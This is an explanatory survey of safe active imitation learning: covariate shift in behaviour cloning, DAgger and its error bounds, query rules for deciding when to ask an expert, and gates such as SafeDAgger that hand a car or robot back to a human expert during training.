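# Safe active imitation learning: when to ask the expert, and how to avoid unsafe actions during training

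## Imitation, queries and unsafe trial actions

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. The expert is usually a person but can also be a hand-written controller or a planning algorithm. The approach suits tasks that people can do more easily than they can describe. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) gives driving as a typical example, which people can demonstrate but find hard to program.

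In active imitation learning, the program chooses when to ask the expert for help, because the expert's time is scarce. Safe imitation learning requires the program to avoid doing damage during training as well as afterwards. These aims conflict because the most useful questions tend to be about situations the expert never gets into, and the program usually reaches those by making a mistake.

The running example is a car that learns to steer from a human driver. Five times a second, the car's computer receives a camera image and sets the steering angle. The car's situation at that moment is the state, and the steering angle is the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The policy in training is the learner, and the human driver is the expert. An episode is one full drive, and H is the number of decisions in it, so a 200-second drive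 has H = 1,000. A reset returns the car to the start after an episode or a crash. In a simulator, a reset takes almost no time or effort. Gao, Gautam and colleagues observe in *Physical AI* (2026) that attempts with a physical machine use up time, equipment and energy, and that somebody often has to supervise them or put things back in place.

### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. A human drives several episodes while the computer records each state and the action the human took there. A supervised learning algorithm then fits a policy to these pairs without asking the driver anything further. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the usual measures of fit. For a steering angle, the algorithm minimises the squared difference between the learner's angle and the human's. For a choice among a few distinct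 actions, it raises the policy's probability of choosing the human's action.

Supervised learning of this sort relies on the assumption that the examples met in use come from the same distribution as the training examples. That is reasonable for a program that sorts photographs, where a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next, but it fails in driving, where a steering error changes the next image. In Bagnell's account, the learner sometimes steers a little differently from the human, and the car leaves the middle of the road. The camera now shows a view that hardly occurs in the recordings, so another error becomes more likely, and the car moves further from anything the human demonstrated. Researchers call the gap between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches when it acts *covariate shift*.

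Bagnell describes such a failure in a learner that steers a kart in a video game, and rules out too little data and too simple a model as causes. A linear rule is adequate for predicting the human's steering. The rule's error on held-out recordings is close to its error on the training recordings, which rules out overfitting, and a very large data set does not fix the problem. Ordinary problems can cause the first deviation and start the drift. Santana lists limited model capacity, noisy sensors, randomness in the environment and inconsistent demonstrators.

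On a highway the drift can cause a collision or take the car off the road, and *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that driving data sets rarely show what people do just before either happens. The same paper says cloning has worked for simple behaviour such as following another car on a freeway. The failures come from poor coverage, so cloning is a good method when recordings can easily cover the situations that come up, as they can in car following.

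The problem is nearly as old as the field. In 1988, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small neural network that steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. The network learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, though some later accounts, including *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), describe the training data as recordings of steering. Pomerleau planned to train on a human's driving, but already saw that examples of accurate driving would not teach a network how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

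### What an error can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose that each step costs between 0 (the car is in its lane) and 1 (it is in the ditch), and write J for the total cost that a policy can expect over an episode. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the states that the *expert* visits, that is, the average probability that it picks a different action there. Then

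J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + H²ε.

Until its first error, the learner has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in the kind of states the expert visits, and ε is still its correct error rate. The probability that it makes an error at any of the H steps is therefore at most Hε. In the worst case, every step after that error has a cost of 1, and there are at most H such steps. Multiplying the two gives a bound of H²ε.

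Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a companion bound for a learner that has a low error rate on the states it reaches *itself*:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + κHε,

where κ is the recovery cost, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. For the proof, imagine an episode that the expert drives alone, and then hand the learner one more step at a time, starting from the beginning. Each handover adds at most κ, and adds it only if learner and expert disagree at that step. After H handovers the learner is driving the whole episode, and the additions come to at most κHε. Where the expert can put a mistake right within a few steps, κ is a small constant and the extra cost is of order Hε.

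With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the cloning bound on extra cost is 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000. The interactive bound, with κ = 1, is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

A cost of 1,000 over 1,000 steps means failure at every step, so at these values the cloning bound excludes nothing. A loss this large can occur. The error rate is an average over the episode, so a learner that always errs at the first step, and would never err on the expert's path afterwards, has an error rate of exactly one in a thousand. If the first step is a fork in the road, a wrong turn there can make every later step a failure. If errors are instead spread evenly over the drive and the first one still ruins all that follows, the expected cost is about 368. Ross and colleagues also consider a milder case from sequence prediction, in which one mistake misleads the next prediction without ruining everything, and their formula gives about 284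 mistakes at the same values. Even the smallest of these figures is hundreds of times larger than the interactive bound, which is 1 when κ = 1.

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to interactive training, because ε is an error rate on the expert's states in one bound and on the learner's states in the other. The learner's states are likely to be more varied, and so harder to get right. Bagnell's guarantee is that either the prediction problem becomes too hard for the learner to keep its error at ε, or training produces a policy with only about Hε mistakes. The bound κHε also depends heavily on κ. If one wrong action can spoil the rest of the episode, κ is as large as H, and the bound is H²ε again.

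The quadratic penalty also applies to the amount of data cloning needs. In the standard analysis, which *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) sets out, cloning a task of H steps takes on the order of H² demonstrations to reach a fixed accuracy when every step counts towards the score. Longer demonstrations contain more steps, but those steps depend on each other, so they do not reduce the error as independent examples would. Newer sample-complexity results reduce this penalty under some conditions.

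### DAgger, step by step

To get a low error rate on the states it reaches itself, a learner has to train on them. An early method, forward training, does this by fitting a separate policy for each decision in the episode. It fits the first policy, runs it for one step, then hands control to the expert and fits a second policy to what the expert does next. It then runs both policies in order before handing over again, and continues this way to the end of the episode. Each policy is used on the same distribution of states it was trained on, which stops errors from compounding. However, a drive of 1,000 decisions needs 1,000 policies, and the method produces nothing usable until it has fitted the last one.

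DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed instead, and Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, notes from a university course, still present it as a remedy for covariate shift. It trains a single policy over several rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the computer fits a first policy to the recording. Up to here this is behaviour cloning.
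2. The current policy drives. For every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken. The computer records this answer, but the car does not carry it out.
3. The new pairs join all the earlier ones in a single data set.
4. The learning algorithm fits a new policy to the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat. At the end the designer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

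If the learner drifts towards the verge in one round, the next round's data contain the view from the verge and the expert's correction. The earlier pairs stay in the training set, so the new policy does not unlearn ordinary driving.

To explain why the trained policy should do well on the states it reaches itself, and not just on a mixture of states that other policies reached, Ross and colleagues treat each round as a move in a repeated game. The learner proposes a policy, and its loss is that policy's error rate on the states the policy led to. An algorithm has *no regret* if, over many rounds, its average loss falls to that of the best single policy on those same states. Refitting to all the data has this property for well-behaved (strongly convex) loss functions. At least one policy in the sequence must do no worse than the average on its own states, so if the average is low, that policy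 has the low error that the κHε bound requires. The proof does not guarantee that this policy is the last one, although Bagnell reports that taking the last is usually good enough. When each round can use unlimited driving data and κ is a constant, the number of rounds that the theorem requires grows roughly in proportion to H.

The general form of DAgger also has a mixing probability β. At each step, the car carries out the expert's action with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β. The expert's action goes into the data in either case. As Santana explains, the published formula describes a random switch between the two steering angles, although it looks like a weighted average of them. In the first round β is normally 1, so the expert does all the driving. After that, β may drop straight to 0 or shrink by a fixed factor each round; the theory requires only that its average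 over the rounds tend to zero. If β halves every round, it is 0.0625 in the fifth, and the expert decides about 62 of the 1,000 steps.

Santana writes that mixing reduces the risk of catastrophic errors because the expert can step in when the learner's output is likely to be poor. This holds for the early rounds as a whole, when the learner is weak and β is high. Within a round, however, the switch ignores the state, so the expert is as likely to be steering on an empty straight as on a cliff road. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) also object in *DropoutDAgger* that plain DAgger executes the learner's proposed action with probability 1 − β, however unsafe it is. Even at β = 0.9, the learner has about a 65% chance of controlling at least one of the ten steps in a two-second bend.

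Ross and colleagues had a different reason for mixing. Early policies make many mistakes and fill the data set with states that a better policy will never visit. They tested DAgger on the video game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. A cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from some way off and so never showed how to get free. DAgger learned to get free. The results gave modest support for mixing. Mario covered an average distance of 3,030 per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300, when β halved each round, and 2,980 when β fell immediately to zero. When β shrank by only a tenth per round, learning was markedly slower and had not levelled off after 20 rounds, because more expert control kept the learner away from the states it needed to see.

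### Learning to recover by going wrong

Experiments in the game Super Tux Kart show both the strength and the danger of DAgger. A human demonstrated how to steer round a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Each round of training was one lap, about 1,000 decisions at five a second. Cloned policies did not improve with more laps from the human, because the laps were all much alike, and by Bagnell's account they failed three or four times per lap. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training, and never fell off after 15.

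The expert drove only the first lap of data collection (β = 1), and learned policies drove the rest (β = 0). A freshly cloned policy therefore drove the second lap, on a track where cloned policies fell off several times a lap. The game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall. Ross and colleagues scored the policies by their falls but did not penalize falls during data collection, which is reasonable in a game.

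DAgger collects the data that cloning lacks by letting an unfinished policy make mistakes while an expert watches, which is the difficulty with using it on a real road. If the car never went near the verge, the data set would contain no corrections from there. A designer can sometimes get such data in another way, and Pomerleau suggested starting with simulated images for this reason. DAgger itself has no rule for distinguishing mistakes that are useful for training from those that would end the experiment.

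It is also not very active, meaning that it does little to choose its questions. The expert must answer in every state the car visits, which comes to 1,000 answers per drive, most of them about stretches of road the learner has already mastered.

### Kinds of query, and what to count

A query is a request for the expert to say or show what to do. Queries take several forms, which affect safety differently.

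A *label* is the expert's action for a single state. When DAgger collects labels, the human in the car turns a disconnected steering wheel as if it controlled the car. Each label improves the next policy, but it would protect the car now only if the system waited for the label and carried out the action. Waiting is possible for a program that plans deliveries but not for a car at speed.

In a *whole demonstration*, the expert controls the episode from reset to end. This is as safe as the expert is, but it mostly yields more of the familiar states that helped the cloned karts so little.

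In a *takeover*, the expert controls the car for a stretch, starting from a state the learner reached. This supplies a label for every step, shows a full recovery, and gets the car out of trouble in time. Forward training relies on takeovers at fixed times. The more practical methods need a gate, a rule for deciding at each step whether the learner or the expert acts.

These differences make it hard to express the expert effort a method requires as one number. The usual measure is N, the number of labels. A driver who watches a 200-second episode and takes over for five seconds produces 25 labels, but has to watch closely for the full 200 seconds. Labeling 25 stored images at a desk gives the same N with much less effort.

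A report of results should separate expert effort, training-time harm (failures while the policy is still learning) and the quality of the final policy. Menda and colleagues separate the last two more clearly than most. In tests with simulated machines, they recorded the average reward of the expert and learner acting together during training, and separately the average reward of the learner acting alone. In a simulated running robot, behaviour cloning was perfectly safe by the first measure, because only the expert acted during data collection, but it produced a poor learner. Plain DAgger produced a good learner but lost reward during training. Their own method, which lets the learner act only when it is confident and its action is close to the expert's, did well on both measures.

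That comparison leaves out expert effort, as the paper states. The gate compares the learner's action with the expert's at every step, so the expert must always be available. This is no burden when the expert is another program, but with a human driver, the safest method in the test would save no labels. Gao and colleagues describe the opposite problem. Fewer interventions make a robot cheaper to run, but withholding help that it needs can make it unsafe.

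### Four meanings of "unsafe"

Authors use "unsafe" in at least four senses, and a method that is safe in one sense can be dangerous in another. Claims about harm during training are therefore clear only when the term is defined.

The easiest meaning of "unsafe" to apply is *deviation from the expert*, which gates derived from DAgger commonly use. Menda and colleagues test a version of the rule from SafeDAgger, an earlier variant, that lets the learner act as long as its action stays within a threshold distance of the expert's. Nobody has to describe the hazards in advance, but distance from the expert measures danger poorly. A steering error of three degrees is harmless in an empty car park but may be fatal beside a drop. As Menda and colleagues object, any single threshold will therefore be too strict far from danger or too lax close to it.

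Another meaning is *entry into a known failure set*. The designer lists the states that count as failures, such as being off the road or touching another car, and an action is unsafe if it leads to one of them or is too likely to. Methods with explicit constraints, methods that train a predictor of failure, and experiments that count falls or collisions all use this definition. It matches what people usually fear, but it requires someone to write the list and some way to predict where an action will lead. Menda and colleagues would ideally let the learner act whenever the probability of reaching an unsafe state is low enough. Because they have no model of how the system moves, they rely instead on closeness to the expert and the learner's confidence, and then judge the outcome by average reward. Their paper therefore contains three different standards of safety, which are not guaranteed to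 agree.

In the theory of learning without resets, an action is "unsafe" if it causes a catastrophe, meaning an event from which no later action can recover. Methods that ask for help in unfamiliar states aim to prevent this kind of harm. A fall from the track in Super Tux Kart belongs to the failure set, but it is reversible because the game repairs it at once. The same fall would be irreversible for a physical vehicle. Whether an event is a catastrophe therefore depends partly on which resets are available. Gao and colleagues note that a robot's failure may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which its plan cannot continue. A learner cannot rely on trial and error to avoid such events, since the first trial may leave no chance of a second. When the recovery cost is as large as the rest of the run, the interactive bound loses its advantage over cloning.

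Finally, an event may count as unsafe because it *would have been unlikely with the expert in control*. Methods that keep a set of plausible models of the expert, and act only where those models agree, aim at guarantees of this type. This definition differs from deviation because it applies to what happens over the whole run rather than to a single action. A learner can stay within its steering threshold at each of 1,000 steps but drift steadily left and hit a hedge that the human driver would almost never have hit. It can also deviate by passing a parked van much wider than the human would, with no unusual result. The definition needs no list of hazards, so it covers those that nobody thought of. However, it can't hold the learner to a higher standard than the expert's. If the human habitually drives too close to the car in front, a learner that does the same counts as safe, and so does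 a resulting collision if it was about as likely with the human driving.

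## Choosing which states to ask about

DAgger has the human label every state of a drive. The human would have far less to do if the learner asked only about the few states whose labels would change its policy. Choosing which examples to label is an old topic in classification, where it is called *active learning*, and most query rules for imitation learning adapt ideas from it.

### Why ordinary active learning does not transfer

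Ordinary active learning assumes that unlabelled examples are easy to get but labels are not. Suppose a program has to learn how far a car may stray from the middle of the lane before a certain driver steers back, and that this driver has one fixed threshold. A passive learner gets the driver's answer for positions drawn at random, and needs on the order of 1,000 answers for an error rate of one in a thousand. An active learner can draw 1,000 positions without labels, sort them by distance from the middle of the lane, and ask about the one halfway through the list. The answer determines the labels for half of the positions, and the learner repeats the step on the other half. About ten questions are enough, because the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

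Richer policies have no single middle to ask about, but a similar rule works if the learner asks about a state only when two policies that fit every answer so far disagree on it. As Judah, Fern and colleagues explain in *Active Imitation Learning* (2014), the logarithmic saving requires realizability, meaning that the expert's policy is among those the learner considers. The set of policies must also have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of states that the set can label in every possible way. Finally, the disagreement coefficient must be finite, so that the region where the remaining policies disagree shrinks roughly in proportion to their errors. No active method improves on passive learning for every problem with a finite VC dimension.

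Active learning also needs a supply of unlabelled examples from the right distribution. For a photograph sorter, this is a folder of photographs. For imitation, the examples are the states the expert would visit, and the learner can reach those only by running the expert's policy, which means asking the expert for an action at every step. Reaching one unlabelled state at step 50 of a drive therefore takes about 50 questions. By the time the learner has a pool to choose from, the expert has supplied about as many labels as passive learning needs.

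A designer could instead treat all possible states as equally likely, but an ordinary active learner then tends to ask about states where the expert's answer is useless. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, give the example of riding a bicycle. In many combinations of lean, speed of lean and handlebar angle, the bicycle is already falling and no action can save it.

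### The reduction of Judah and colleagues

The learner can avoid this problem by drawing the unlabelled states from its own policies, which a simulator can run without the expert. The simplest version modifies forward training, which fits a separate policy for each step. For each step in turn, the simulator runs the policies for the earlier steps, and an ordinary active learner chooses which of the resulting states the expert should label.

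The main algorithm, RAIL (Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning), trains one policy for all steps:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Run it in the simulator to generate unlabelled states from all parts of the episode.
3. Let an active learner question the expert about chosen states until a new policy has an error rate of at most e on that distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new policy, for H rounds in all, and keep the last one.

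The starting states of an episode don't depend on the policy, so the first round produces a policy that usually agrees with the expert at the first step. The states at the second step then resemble the expert's, and the next round extends the agreement to them. If the average error rate over H steps is e, the total error probability is at most He, so each round lowers the probability of agreement by at most He. After H rounds, the policy matches the expert through a whole episode with probability at least 1 − H²e. When it fails to match, it can lose at most H, so its regret, the shortfall against the expert, is at most H³e.

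Let ε be the regret the designer will accept over an episode. RAIL needs an error rate of e = ε/H³ in every round. Where the logarithmic saving holds, that takes on the order of log(H³/ε) labels per round and H log(H³/ε) in total. The passive method needs only an error rate of ε/H², which takes on the order of H²/ε independent states. Getting one independent state from the expert can take up to H labels, so the passive total is on the order of H³/ε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the active method needs 100 × ln(10,000,000), or about 1,600 labels, and the passive method needs 10 million.

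These are upper bounds, so their ratio does not predict the actual saving in labels. If active learning gains nothing in any round, RAIL may need H times as many labels as the passive method, or a billion labels in this example, because it requires a lower error rate. Without realizability, when even the best available policy disagrees with the expert at some rate e\*, the regret bound becomes (e\* + e)H³. At H = 100, an unavoidable disagreement rate of one in a million adds 1 to the bound, ten times the allowance. The analysis also assumes that the expert always gives the same answer in the same state.

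For their experiments, Judah and colleagues modified RAIL to ask the expert fewer questions. This practical version keeps the labels from earlier rounds, as DAgger does, and asks one question before it refreshes the pool. It chooses the question using *query by committee*. Five policies each learn from a different random resample of the labelled data, and the learner measures how evenly they split over what to do in a state. It then multiplies this measure by an estimate of how common such states are in the simulated episodes.

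The tests covered balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a bicycle, a battle in a strategy game, a simulated five-lane highway, and the pronunciation of English words. Programs or a labelled word list, rather than people, served as the expert. On the cart, the learner balanced the pole as well as the expert after 30 to 35 questions, while a learner that followed the expert's path needed about 100 to come close. On the bicycle, the first learner needed just over 50. When it asked its questions in batches of 100, the whole first batch was about states from policies that crash early, and performance fell.

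Learners that treated all states as equally likely asked almost all their questions about states where the bicycle was falling or had fallen. On the simulated highway, the same approach combined with a committee did about as well as the full method, because a driver can give an informative answer in almost any highway state. Knowing the right distribution over states therefore helps more when recovery is impossible from more of the state space.

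When the learner asks about a bicycle that can no longer be kept from falling, Judah and colleagues suggest letting the expert answer "bad", which would mark the state as one to avoid. In earlier work, they had used these answers to choose later questions but not to improve the policy. Expert demonstrations seldom include states where the bicycle is close to falling or already falling, but a label can teach recovery only while the bicycle can still be saved.

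Weighting by frequency separates the two only roughly, and it also lowers the scores of states that are rare, dangerous and still recoverable. Suppose the committee splits three to two at an icy bend that makes up one in 1,000 simulated states, and four to one at a junction that makes up one in 50. The entropy of the votes, a standard measure of how evenly they divide, is 0.67 at the bend and 0.50 at the junction. After weighting, the junction scores about 15 times higher, even if a mistake there only delays the car by a few seconds while a mistake at the bend destroys it.

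### Disagreement, and experts with two good answers

Committee votes suit a choice among a few distinct actions. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the equivalent score is the variance of the committee's predictions, which other methods use to decide when to hand over control. Both scores are based on predicted actions. Other scores use only the state's distance from states that already have labels, or estimate how much an answer would improve the policy's results.

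Scores based on actions are misleading when the expert has more than one good option. Suppose the expert passes a bollard in the middle of the road on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Each committee member votes for whichever side is more common in its own resample. A three-to-two split is likely after 200 passes and still likely after 2,000, because more data does not make the expert favor either side. On a stretch of verge that the learner has hardly seen, the committee may split four to one. Because that is less disagreement, the learner asks about the bollard instead, and another "left" or "right" teaches it nothing new.

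*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more queries can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the expert, and more queries won't remove it. The learner's uncertainty is epistemic at the verge and aleatoric at the bollard. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, criticize action-based scores for mixing the two, which leads to needless queries in regions the data already covers well.

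Variance can also fail in the opposite direction. If the human steers around the bollard ten degrees to the left and ten degrees to the right about equally often, policies trained to minimise squared error each learn an average close to zero. After 200 passes, their predictions typically lie within about a degree of each other. Because the variance is low, the learner does not query the human, even though the predicted angle leads straight into the bollard.

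A partial remedy is to compare the committee's probabilities instead of its votes. The learner computes the entropy of the committee's average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of its members' predictions. Near the bollard, the five policies might put the probability of "left" at 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54. All five are close to even, so the difference is only about 0.002. On the verge, the probabilities might be 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05. Each policy strongly favors one direction, but some are wrong, and the difference is about 0.41. The learner therefore asks about the verge. This method works only if the policies can represent an even choice, which a policy that outputs a single angle cannot.

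### Selective sampling with a noisy expert

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, give a query rule with guarantees for experts whose answers vary. They treat each answer as a random draw, and the learner tries to copy the expert's most likely action. The *margin* of a state is the probability of that action minus the probability of the next most likely one. The learner fits a model of the expert and updates it after every answer. In each state, it also calculates the most that another model consistent with the past answers could differ from the current one. It asks the expert only if the estimated margin is no more than a fixed multiple of that difference, which roughly means that under some plausible model, another action could be the most likely.

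At a junction where the expert turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, the margin is 0.4. Single answers remain unpredictable, but the questions stop once the plausible models all put "left" clearly ahead. At the bollard the margin is zero, so the learner may go on asking for ever. The theory does not remove this problem, but it does count it. For any chosen margin m, the number of labels N is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

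H × L(m) + (H/m²) × Σ R·d.

L(m) is the number of steps, over all episodes, at which the expert's noise-free policy would be in a state with a margin of m or less. The sum runs over the H steps of an episode. R is the regret of the regression method that fits the model. For a finite set of models, R grows with the logarithm of the number of models. The *eluder dimension* d measures the length of the longest sequence of states in which a learner that is nearly right about all the earlier states could still be wrong about each new one. For linear models, d is proportional to the number of parameters. Halving the margin from 0.4 to 0.2 quadruples the second term.

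L(m) counts only states on the path of the expert's noise-free policy, which makes the assumption more realistic for driving. A human driver may be confident in ordinary traffic but hesitant in an emergency they would rarely get into. A DAgger-style analysis would need clear answers wherever the learner goes, including in that emergency.

The case for asking questions at all is also much stronger when the expert is noisy. Sekhari and colleagues construct a task in which any method that only watches noisy demonstrations needs on the order of 2^H of them, even though the best action has a clear margin throughout. A long demonstration from such an expert nearly always contains a slip, after which it no longer shows what a good run looks like. An expert who takes the best action 90% of the time completes 100 steps without a slip about once in 38,000 attempts. A learner that can choose which states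 to ask about avoids this exponential growth. In a cart-and-pole test, the interactive algorithm matched methods that ask much more often.

The rule was designed to reduce the number of labels needed. It does not protect the system, because at every step the learner acts and moves to the next state before deciding whether to ask about the state it just left.

### Scoring the state instead of the action

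CRSAIL, a rule from Firouzkouhi and colleagues, scores each state by its distance from the fifth-nearest state with an expert label, ignoring the learner's predicted actions. A large distance means the state is unfamiliar. The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that sets a limit by ranking past scores, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution.

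To set the threshold, the learner first clones the expert from an initial set of demonstrations and then drives several episodes alone. The program computes a score for every state in those episodes and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For n calibration states and a chosen α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 states and α = 0.93, that is the 70th smallest score. The learner then drives one whole episode at a time, and after each episode the expert labels every state whose score exceeds the threshold. The threshold stays fixed, but questions become rarer as the labelled set grows and the learner spends more time in familiar states. Recalibrating during training largely removed this decline, because what counted as unfamiliar then depended on the states the learner was currently visiting.

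The conformal guarantee adds little to the case for CRSAIL, which rests on its experiments. If future states were interchangeable with the calibration states, at least a share 1 − α of them would need no label, but that is only 7% at α = 0.93. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge that the states are not interchangeable, because the policy keeps changing and successive states depend on each other.

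These experiments used three simulated machines, with trained programs as experts and 25 runs of each method per task. The comparison included EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, two variants of DAgger that ask the expert in states where an ensemble of policies disagrees. ThriftyDAgger also uses an estimate of safety.

| Task | CRSAIL's labels, as a share of DAgger's | Most economical rival's labels, as a share of DAgger's |
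|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3.4% | 9.8% (ThriftyDAgger) |
| Pushing an object with a robot arm | 28.3% | 54.2% (EnsembleDAgger) |
| One-legged hopping | 36.7% | 27.6% (ThriftyDAgger) |

All of CRSAIL's runs on the pendulum and the arm reached at least 95% of the expert's reward, as did 24 of 25 on the hopper. It needed about 65% fewer labels than the most label-efficient competing method on the pendulum and 48% fewer on the arm, but a third more on the hopper. The hopper expert tends to fall after a few hops, so its demonstrations include failing states, and a state's novelty becomes a less reliable sign that the learner needs help. Low values of α were less reliable on the arm, where only 60 to 80% of runs reached expert level at α = 0.5, compared with all runs at 0.91 and above.

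A learner that chooses questions by distance from known states avoids the bollard problem, because it stops asking once it has enough labels nearby. But it can miss places where a small change of state calls for a different action. For example, two positions just short of a bollard may be half a metre apart, yet one requires steering left and the other right. Firouzkouhi and colleagues give such critical regions as a reason to include action similarity in a future version of their method.

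### Asking for a demonstration before trouble starts

In *SAFARI*, Di Palo and Johns (2020) apply a novelty score to states the robot has not reached yet. The robot alternates between its cloned policy and a second network, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, to predict where the policy will take it over the next several steps. A third network, trained to reconstruct demonstration states corrupted by noise, does poorly on states unlike those in its training data. If its average reconstruction error over the predicted states exceeds a set multiple of its average error on the training data, the robot stops and requests a demonstration. All three networks are then retrained with the new demonstration added to the data.

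A whole demonstration takes more work from the human than a single label, but with a robot arm it is far easier to give, because few people could name the correct motor command at a given instant. Di Palo and Johns tested the method in simulation, on moving and stacking cubes and fitting a nut over a peg, and with a physical robot, on moving an object across a table. They report that it produced better policies than the same number of demonstrations collected in advance. One of their baselines stopped the robot at random moments to ask for help. This is a useful control because any request made partway through the learner's own attempt yields states that ordinary demonstrations lack.

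The forecast is least reliable in states the demonstrations don't cover, where the robot most needs it, because the network that predicts future states was trained only on those same demonstrations. Averaging can also hide a single state with a high error. If nine predicted states have the normal error of 1 and the tenth has an error of 6, the average is 1.5, so the robot would carry on if the threshold were twice the normal error.

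### Asking where a mistake would be expensive

*Expected myopic gain*, which Judah and colleagues describe among earlier methods, accounts for how bad a mistake would be, which none of the scores so far do. For each possible question, the learner calculates how much its policy would improve after each possible answer, then averages over the answers. This is an inverse reinforcement learning method, so the learner infers the reward that the expert seems to pursue and then plans to obtain it. The learner therefore needs a model of the system's dynamics and an efficient planner, and Judah and colleagues note that such methods had been demonstrated only on small problems.

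An average can still hide a rare disaster, so *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) ranks states by *value at risk* instead. The learner samples many reward functions that are plausible given the demonstrations. For each candidate state, it computes how much its current policy would lose under each reward function compared with the best policy for that function. It then takes a high percentile of these losses and asks about the state where this percentile is highest.

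Suppose 100 equally plausible reward functions remain. At a roundabout, the policy loses 1 under all of them. On a bridge, it loses 10 under six of them and nothing under the other 94. The average loss is 1 at the roundabout and 0.6 on the bridge, so a learner that uses averages asks about the roundabout. The 95th percentile is 1 at the roundabout and 10 on the bridge, so the risk-aware learner asks about the bridge. If only four of the 100 reward functions gave a loss on the bridge, the 95th percentile there would be zero, however large those four losses were.

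A learner that models rewards can ask the expert for judgments as well as actions. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli have the expert say which of two short runs is better. They found that choosing the pairs actively could be much more efficient than choosing them at random. *A New Framework For Query Efficient Active Imitation Learning* describes a learner that asks a person to comment on whether an action in a given state is good or safe. Such a question makes sense even when a bicycle is already falling, because the person can easily say that the state is bad but cannot name a right action.

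### Questions that need no trial action

Asking about a state puts nobody at risk if the state comes from a simulator or an archive. RAIL's early policies can crash the simulated bicycle hundreds of times, and a driver can label stored images from a near miss without going near the edge of a road. CRSAIL and the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues lack this protection when they run on a physical machine, because the learner acts before it asks. In the pendulum experiment, where leaving the expert's usual states leads to failure, the longer and more successful episodes produced fewer questions. A real machine would therefore reach many of the most useful states by failing.

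The quality of simulated questions depends on the accuracy of the simulator, as Judah and colleagues say of their own method. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the car never skids, so the pool of candidate states contains no skids for a score to select. Recordings of the expert's own driving rarely show the car in trouble. A designer can add near misses from other drivers or build dangerous states by hand, but must already know which dangers to include.

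## Handing control to the expert when the learner is in doubt

On a physical machine, asking the expert prevents harm only if the question comes before the learner acts and the expert then takes over. A gate decides at every step whether to hand over control. The gates in this section measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's, or how uncertain the learner is, which is easier than estimating the probability of failure directly.

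### SafeDAgger: predicting the deviation

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call a state safe when the squared difference between the learner's steering angle and the expert's is at most a threshold τ. Checking this directly would take a query at every step. SafeDAgger instead trains a second network, the safety classifier, to predict the answer from features that the learner's own network extracts from the camera image. The expert first drives to produce one set of recordings for the learner and another for the classifier. In each later round, the gate follows this rule:

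```
SafeDAgger, in state s
    if the classifier predicts (learner(s) − expert(s))² ≤ τ
        execute learner(s)
    else
        execute expert(s)
        add (s, expert(s)) to the data
```

After the round, both networks train again on the enlarged data. The labels require no expert effort beyond the takeovers, because the expert is already driving in every state that the classifier flags as unsafe.

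A classifier trained on the expert's driving could be as unreliable off the expert's path as the learner is. Zhang and Cho argue that the classifier's task is easier, because telling a crowded road from an empty one is simpler than choosing a steering angle, and that its separate recordings make it more robust. But if SafeDAgger's classifier wrongly classifies a state as safe, the expert never labels that state, so the classifier gets no example that would correct the mistake.

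Zhang and Cho tested the method in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a rule-based program that read the positions and speeds of other cars directly from the simulator, while the learner received only camera images. They set τ = 0.0025, which allows the learner's steering to differ from the expert's by 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. A cloned policy stayed within this limit in 77.7% of the training examples.

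With the gate on, even the cloned policy completed its laps of the test tracks without damage. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner completed its laps without damage on its own. Plain DAgger improved more slowly on the same number of training examples, and extra demonstrations alone did not produce a good policy.

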